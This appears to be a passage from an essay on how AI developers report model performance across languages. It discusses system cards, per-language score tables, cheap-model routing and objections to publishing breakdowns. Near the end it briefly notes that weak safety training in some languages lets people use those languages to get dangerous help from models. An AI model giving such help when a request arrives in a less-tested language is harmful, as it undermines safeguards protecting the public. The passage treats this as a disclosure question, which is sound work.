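The unevenness measure can also penalise a model for doing unusually well in a hard language. Suppose typical models score 85%, 84%, 83%, 80% and 20% in the five languages. A's ratios are about 1.1 in the first four and 0.4 in the fifth, while B's are about 0.9 in the first four and 3.1 in the fifth. The measure is 0.30 for A and 0.64 for B, so A looks fairer, even though B is uneven only because it does much better than expected in the hardest language. Readers need to see the individual ratios to tell this apart from a failure.

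### Which figures to use

No single figure suits every purpose, but two or three together are usually enough.

| Purpose | Figures to report |
|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Per-language average; lowest score, or the average of the lowest tenth in a large benchmark; number of languages above a threshold chosen in advance |
| Choosing a system for particular languages | Each system's score in each of those languages, with its margin of error |
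| Tracking progress | Number of languages above the threshold at each date; number that got worse; scores of the languages that were weakest at the start |

In a ranking, A's entry would read "average 76%, lowest 8%, four of five languages at 60% or above", and B's would read "average 74%, lowest 62%, five of five". If the systems lead on different figures, reporting that is better than combining the figures into another score. Developers who rank systems by the number of people served can add the speaker-weighted average, but it shouldn't replace the lowest score.

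Rankings should also keep different tasks separate. In the *DEPART* study, the particular combination of model and test accounted for 46% of the variation in reasoning scores, while general differences between models accounted for only 13%. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that a single score for multilingual reasoning is misleading.

Someone choosing a system for particular languages doesn't need a summary figure that covers every language. An organisation that works only in the first four languages should choose A, despite its very low score in the fifth. One that needs all five could use A for the first four and B for the fifth, for an average of 86.8% and a lowest score of 62%.

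Tracking progress requires testing the same languages at the same difficulty each time. The lowest score alone can mislead, because it may belong to a different language from one test to the next. If B's score in its fifth language rose from 62% to 70% while its score in the fourth fell from 74% to 68%, its lowest score would rise by six points even though it had become worse in one language.

A progress report should state how many languages were tested for the first time and leave them out of comparisons with earlier scores. *GlobalBench* rewards researchers for adding a dataset in an untested language, because that language's utility then rises from zero to whatever existing systems score. This is a good incentive to test more languages, but the score rises without any improvement in the systems.

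## What developers publish and what a usable report contains

Developers usually release a model with a *system card*, a document describing the tests they ran on it. A buyer who wants to know how well the model handles a particular language will often look there first. Some cards give a score for each language, but others give only an average.

OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o included an early breakdown of scores by language. OpenAI worked with outside researchers to build tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. One test was a translation of ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. In Amharic, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 6.1% right and GPT-4o got 71.4%. Guessing would give about 25%, so GPT-3.5 Turbo probably often failed to give a valid answer. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 included a table of scores in 13 languages.

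### Three levels of detail from one company

In early 2026, Anthropic compared English with low-resource languages in a system card for the first time, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used two multiple-choice tests. GMMLU is Global MMLU, the exam questions in 42 languages that Singh and colleagues published. MILU tests knowledge rooted in Indian culture, in ten Indian languages and English. Anthropic also ran models from Google and OpenAI on both tests. These are some of the GMMLU results, in percent:

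| | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1 | 92.9 | 93.9 | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| 15 high-resource languages | 91.1 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| 14 mid-resource languages | 90.0 | 90.2 | 91.6 | 90.9 | 92.5 |
| 12 low-resource languages | 81.3 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Igbo | 77.9 | 76.7 | 80.8 | 85.3 | 88.1 |
| Yoruba | 73.2 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
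| All 42 languages | 87.9 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 91.8 |

Sonnet's average rose by 0.8 points from version 4.5 to 4.6. Yoruba gained seven points, while Igbo lost about one and replaced Yoruba as the weakest language. The card gives no margins of error for these scores, so the drop in Igbo may be noise. But the Igbo scores give no reason to think the new version is better for Igbo speakers, although the average alone would suggest that it is.

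Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro have the same average. Opus is slightly ahead in English and the two upper tiers, while GPT-5.2 Pro is ahead in the bottom tier, by 4.5 points in Igbo. Gemini 3 Pro leads in every row, so it would come first under any weighting.

Gemini's lead may be partly due to the settings. Anthropic ran each company's model with that company's defaults, and on a sample of 100 English questions Gemini typically produced 1,078 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per question, against 127 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Sonnet 4.6 scored about seven points higher on this test with reasoning at the maximum than with it turned off, a larger difference than between any two averages in the table. A customer who turns reasoning off to save money will probably get lower scores than these.

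A model can have a smaller gap to English simply because it scores lower in English. On MILU, Anthropic reports an average gap of 2.3 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 2.7 for Opus 4.6. Both models average 89.4% over the ten Indian languages, so the difference comes entirely from Sonnet's lower English score.

By September, the breakdown by language was gone from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which gives only one average for each test, 94.0% on GMMLU and 93.0% on MILU. By the bound worked out earlier, up to five of 42 languages could score 50% or less and the average could still be 94%. The Sonnet 4.6 results make that unlikely, but no figure in the newer card rules it out. Anthropic wrote in the Sonnet 4.6 card that it was working on low-resource languages, but readers cannot tell from the newer card whether Igbo has improved.

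Some of the breakdown returned later in a different form. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page of documentation for developers, gives GMMLU scores for four models as a percentage of each model's own English score. The most capable of the four is Fable 5.2, which came out on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Here is what the three documents disclose about the model each one was mainly describing, or the strongest one on the list:

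| Model | Test | Languages | Average | Weakest language shown | Its gap to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | GMMLU | 42 | 88.7% | Igbo, 76.7% | 16.2 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | MILU | 11 | 89.6% | Malayalam, 87.0% | 4.7 points |
| Fable 5.1 | GMMLU | 42 | 94.0% | not given | not given |
| Fable 5.1 | MILU | 11 | 93.0% | not given | not given |
| Fable 5.2 | GMMLU | 15 shown, of 42 | not given | Yoruba, 98.5% of English | 1.5% of the English score |

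The 15 languages on the documentation page are English and the 14 in MMMLU, OpenAI's translation of the same exam questions. Only two of them, Swahili and Yoruba, are among the 12 languages in the bottom tier of the Sonnet 4.6 card. The page omits Igbo and Chichewa, the two languages in which Sonnet 4.6 did worst, so the weakest language on the page, Yoruba, may not be the weakest in the test.

Like the gaps to English discussed earlier, scores relative to English don't show how good the model is in any language. They also make errors look rarer than they are. Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the four models, gets 87.0% of its English score in Yoruba. If it scored 90% in English, it would score 78% in Yoruba, and its error rate would be 22% in Yoruba, more than double the 10% in English.

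Small differences between these averages mean little. The Fable 5.1 card gives GMMLU averages of 94.0% for the new model and 93.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5, each from a single run. In the thread *System Card* on Hacker News, a technology forum, a commenter listed figures from the original Fable 5 card, including a GMMLU average of 93.2%. If that figure is right, the two measurements of Fable 5 differ by 0.4 points, the same as the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

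The same comment reports that Fable 5 scored 90.5% on INCLUDE, a collection of questions from local exams in 44 languages. The September card reports only GMMLU and MILU. INCLUDE would have been useful to keep because its questions come from the places where people speak the languages, while most of GMMLU is translated from an American exam set.

### Small gaps, and what the tests leave out

The best models now show only small gaps between languages on this kind of test. On Anthropic's page, Fable 5.2 scores at least 99% of its English score in 13 of the 14 other languages. In Yoruba, Opus 4.6 scored 87% of its English score, and Opus 5.5, a successor released the same year, scores 96%. Poor results on exam questions in Yoruba or Swahili in 2024 do not mean that a leading model is still poor at them.

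The remaining gap for Fable 5.2 is so small that missing answers could change it substantially. Anthropic left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model didn't answer, up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score. If it left out 1.7% of the Yoruba questions and none of the English ones, counting the missing answers as wrong would lower the Yoruba score from 98.5% to 96.8% of the English one and roughly double the gap. That is the worst case, and a developer could let readers calculate the actual effect by publishing the number of missing answers in each language.

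GMMLU and MILU also test only whether the model can read a question and pick the right option. For the Sonnet 4.6 card, the model returned its choice in a fixed computer-readable format, so it did not have to write sentences in Igbo or any other tested language. Writing is harder, as the translation results showed. Neither test covers speech, scanned documents or long conversations in which the model might slip into English. The documentation page advises developers to submit text in its native script instead of a transliteration, which suggests that transliterated text works less well, but it gives no scores for such text, not even for Hindi in Latin letters.

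Safety results by language are rarer still. Anthropic sent Sonnet 4.6 harmful and harmless requests in seven widely spoken languages. The model handled between 99.1% (Russian) and 99.8% (Hindi) of the harmful requests safely. It refused 0.21% of the harmless ones in English and 0.94% in Hindi. Both Hindi results could arise because the model is slightly more likely to refuse any request in Hindi. If Anthropic had published only the results for harmful requests, Hindi would look like the best-served language of the seven. Anthropic ran harder versions of both tests in English only.

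For untested languages, buyers have only general statements. On its documentation page, Anthropic says Claude has "meaningful capabilities" even in languages with few digital resources, and works in most languages that use standard Unicode characters (the common system for encoding text). The first claim may well be true, but no test result could contradict it because Anthropic doesn't define "meaningful". Anthropic sensibly advises developers to test the languages they need.

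### What a usable report contains

A report is usable if a reader can look up the language and task they care about and see how far to trust the score. It needs one row for each combination of language, script and task, and translation needs two rows, one for each direction. Each row should give the number of test items and where they came from, the score with its interval, and the most common kind of failure. Untested combinations should have rows too.

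Some information applies to the whole table and can go above it: the exact model version, the date, the prompt, the amount of reasoning, who or what marked the answers, and how the evaluator counted missing answers. Sonnet 4.6 gained seven points from reasoning, which is a good reason to include the settings.

The Indian health service from the earlier example could write its report like this. Suppose it has now tested health questions in all seven of its language-script pairs, and counts an answer as correct if a nurse who speaks the language would accept it. All the figures are invented.

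*Health questions: average 65%; lowest 0% (Santali); two of seven pairs reliably above the target of 80%. Over all four tasks, 15 of 27 combinations are untested.*

| Language and script | Task | Items | Source of items | Score (95% interval) | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santali, Ol Chiki | Health questions | 20 | Written by speakers | 0% (0–14) | Answers in Hindi (20 of 20) |
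| Manipuri, Meitei | Health questions | 100 | Written by speakers | 31% (23–41) | Answers in Bengali script (52 of 69) |
| Manipuri, Bengali | Health questions | 100 | Written by speakers | 78% (69–85) | Wrong names for medicines |
| Hindi, Latin letters | Health questions | 200 | Hindi items, retyped by speakers | 81% (75–86) | Misread spellings |
| Odia, Odia | Health questions | 200 | Translated from English, checked | 84% (78–88) | Missing steps |
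| Tamil, Tamil | Health questions | 300 | Written by speakers | 90% (86–93) | Missing steps |
| Hindi, Devanagari | Health questions | 400 | Written by speakers | 94% (91–96) | Advice too general |
| Santali, Ol Chiki | Dangerous advice | 0 | – | untested | – |
| Odia, Odia | Dangerous advice | 0 | – | untested | – |

The full report would list the other combinations in the same way, with the weakest languages first because readers are most likely to miss them. Differences between rows can also reflect where the questions came from. The Odia questions are translations, so Odia's lead over Manipuri may come partly from easier or more familiar questions.

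The column for failures takes more work to fill in than the others because someone has to read the wrong answers and sort them. This is worth doing because the same score can call for different remedies. For Meitei script, 52 of the 69 failures were answers in Bengali script. If the nurses would have accepted all 52 in the right script, correcting the script alone would raise the score from 31% to 83%. A clearer instruction or a program that converts one script to the other might be enough, but such simple fixes would not help if the model had misunderstood the questions.

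### Deciding which languages to support

The health service can use the table to decide whether to launch in each language. With only the 65% average, it would have to launch in all of them or none. Four of the seven pairs score above the 80% target, but only Tamil and Hindi in Devanagari have intervals entirely above it. Those two are ready as far as health questions go, though Tamil still needs a test for dangerous advice before launch.

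The scores for Odia, Hindi in Latin letters and Manipuri in Bengali script are too close to the target to show whether the system meets it. These languages should be tested on more questions. If the system scored 84% in Odia again on a test of 400 questions, the interval would start at 80%. Santali has been tested on only 20 questions, but even the top of its interval is far below the target, so it can already be left off the list.

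A developer could use the same approach for a public list of supported languages. The list would state a target for each task and include a language only under the tasks where the system meets the target in that language. "Santali: not supported" is more useful to a clinic than a claim to support 100 languages, and "Odia: reading only" is more useful than a plain yes or no.

A breakdown can also change which model a buyer picks. The Sonnet 4.6 card gives Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro equal averages, but in Somali they score 83.3% and 87.9%. Smaller models vary more between languages. Haiku 5.5 reaches 98% of its English score in Spanish but 87% in Yoruba, while the larger Fable 5.2 exceeds 98% in both. A company might reasonably use Haiku for its Spanish-speaking customers and pay for Fable for its Yoruba-speaking ones. Haiku's average of 96% over the 14 languages would not show the need for a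 different model in Yoruba.

### Sending queries to cheaper models

Many services choose a model for each question rather than for each language. A small, cheap model answers first, and the service passes the question to a larger one only if the small model's confidence seems low. This is called *routing*, and it can treat languages differently even if nobody decided that it should.

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested it in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They ran a small and a larger model from each of three open-weight families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2) on three multiple-choice tests. They measured the small model's confidence as the difference between the probabilities it gave to its first and second choices. They then pooled the questions from all four languages and passed the half with the smallest differences to the larger model.

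This raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 points on reading comprehension and by 2.5 to 5.6 points on sorting texts by topic, compared with passing on a random half. On a harder test of knowledge and reasoning, it was hardly better than chance because the small models were often confident and wrong. Among the fifth of answers they were most confident in, 63% to 86% were wrong.

Questions in some languages were passed to the larger model more often than questions in others. When half of all questions were passed on, the highest and lowest rates among the languages differed by 3 to 30 percentage points, depending on the models and the test. English had the lowest rate on average, at 44%, compared with 51% to 53% for the other languages. The small models were presumably more confident in English, and that confidence was often justified.

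Hossen and colleagues also tried giving every language the same quota for the larger model. This removed the difference in access and lowered overall accuracy only slightly, but it mostly shifted access from the weaker languages to English. English gained 1.4 points on average, while the other three languages lost between 0.3 and 0.6. The worst language's score fell in five of the nine combinations of model family and test, and rose in only one. Equal access to the larger model is therefore not a good goal in itself. A service that wants to protect its weakest languages might do better to give them more than an equal share.

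The study covers only models of up to 4 billion parameters, and none of its four languages has as little text as Igbo. In a language with so little text, a small model's confidence could be a much worse guide to whether its answer is correct. An operator can find out only by recording, for each language, how many questions the system passes to the larger model and how accurate the final answers are. If the small model performs poorly in a language, the simplest fix is to send every question in that language to the larger one.

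Routing also makes a system card harder to interpret. A developer tests one model at a time, but a customer may use a service that switches between two. The larger model's scores then apply to only some of the answers, and that share may differ by language.

### The New Delhi commitment

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, AI companies made voluntary commitments, including one to strengthen evaluation across languages and cultural contexts. The companies that signed it face no legal penalty if they do little about it.

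A promise to evaluate models is also weaker than a promise to publish the results. A company could test 200 languages privately, use the results to improve its models and still release one average. The improvements would help speakers of those languages, but a hospital or school still couldn't compare two models in a particular language. The commitment would be much easier to check if the signatories agreed on a minimum to publish, such as a score for every language they claim to support, from at least one test in which the model has to write.

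A joint commitment has one advantage over separate decisions. A developer that publishes its model's scores in weak languages looks worse than a competitor that publishes only an average, even if the competitor's model is worse in those languages. If all developers publish the same table of scores by language, none of them is put at this disadvantage.

### Objections to publishing the breakdown

A long table of scores by language is useful even though most readers probably won't read all of it, because someone who needs Somali can look up that row. Length is a poor reason to leave the table out, since 42 languages would add about one page to the Fable 5.1 card, which already has more than 200.

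A short summary can also rule out hidden failures if it gives the largest gap as well as the average. In the Sonnet 4.6 card, the 14 mid-resource languages appear only as an average of 90.2%. Given only that average, one of them could have scored as low as 55%, if no language did better than English. But Anthropic also reports the largest gap between English and any other language, 16.2 points for Igbo, so none of the 29 languages without their own row, including these 14, can have scored below 76.7%.

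Developers may also game the scores they have to publish. A company embarrassed by its Igbo score could train on the public Igbo test questions, which would raise the score whether or not the model got better at Igbo. Developers can game an average in the same way, and it is harder to spot. Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping some questions private and testing a few additional languages that change from year to year. Publishing a weakness will also prompt some useful work, such as collecting more Igbo text and hiring Igbo speakers.

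The most serious objection to publishing results for each language is the risk of misuse. If a developer reveals that its safety training works badly in a certain language, people may use that language to get dangerous help. This is a reason to be careful with some results, but not most. A low score for exam questions or text recognition in Odia has no obvious use to an attacker.

The arguments for and against publishing are more evenly matched for safety failures. Attackers can already translate a request into dozens of languages and try each one, so secrecy protects less than it seems to, and speakers of the affected language can't protect themselves from a failure they don't know about. But a published list would save attackers time, and a developer may need months to fix the problem. A reasonable compromise is to tell customers immediately which languages have not passed the safety tests,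 withhold the prompts that got through, and publish the full results once there is a fix. Until then, the developer can also restrict the model's use in those languages. Leaving a language out of the table would be worse than any of these options, because readers would assume the remaining scores cover everything that matters.
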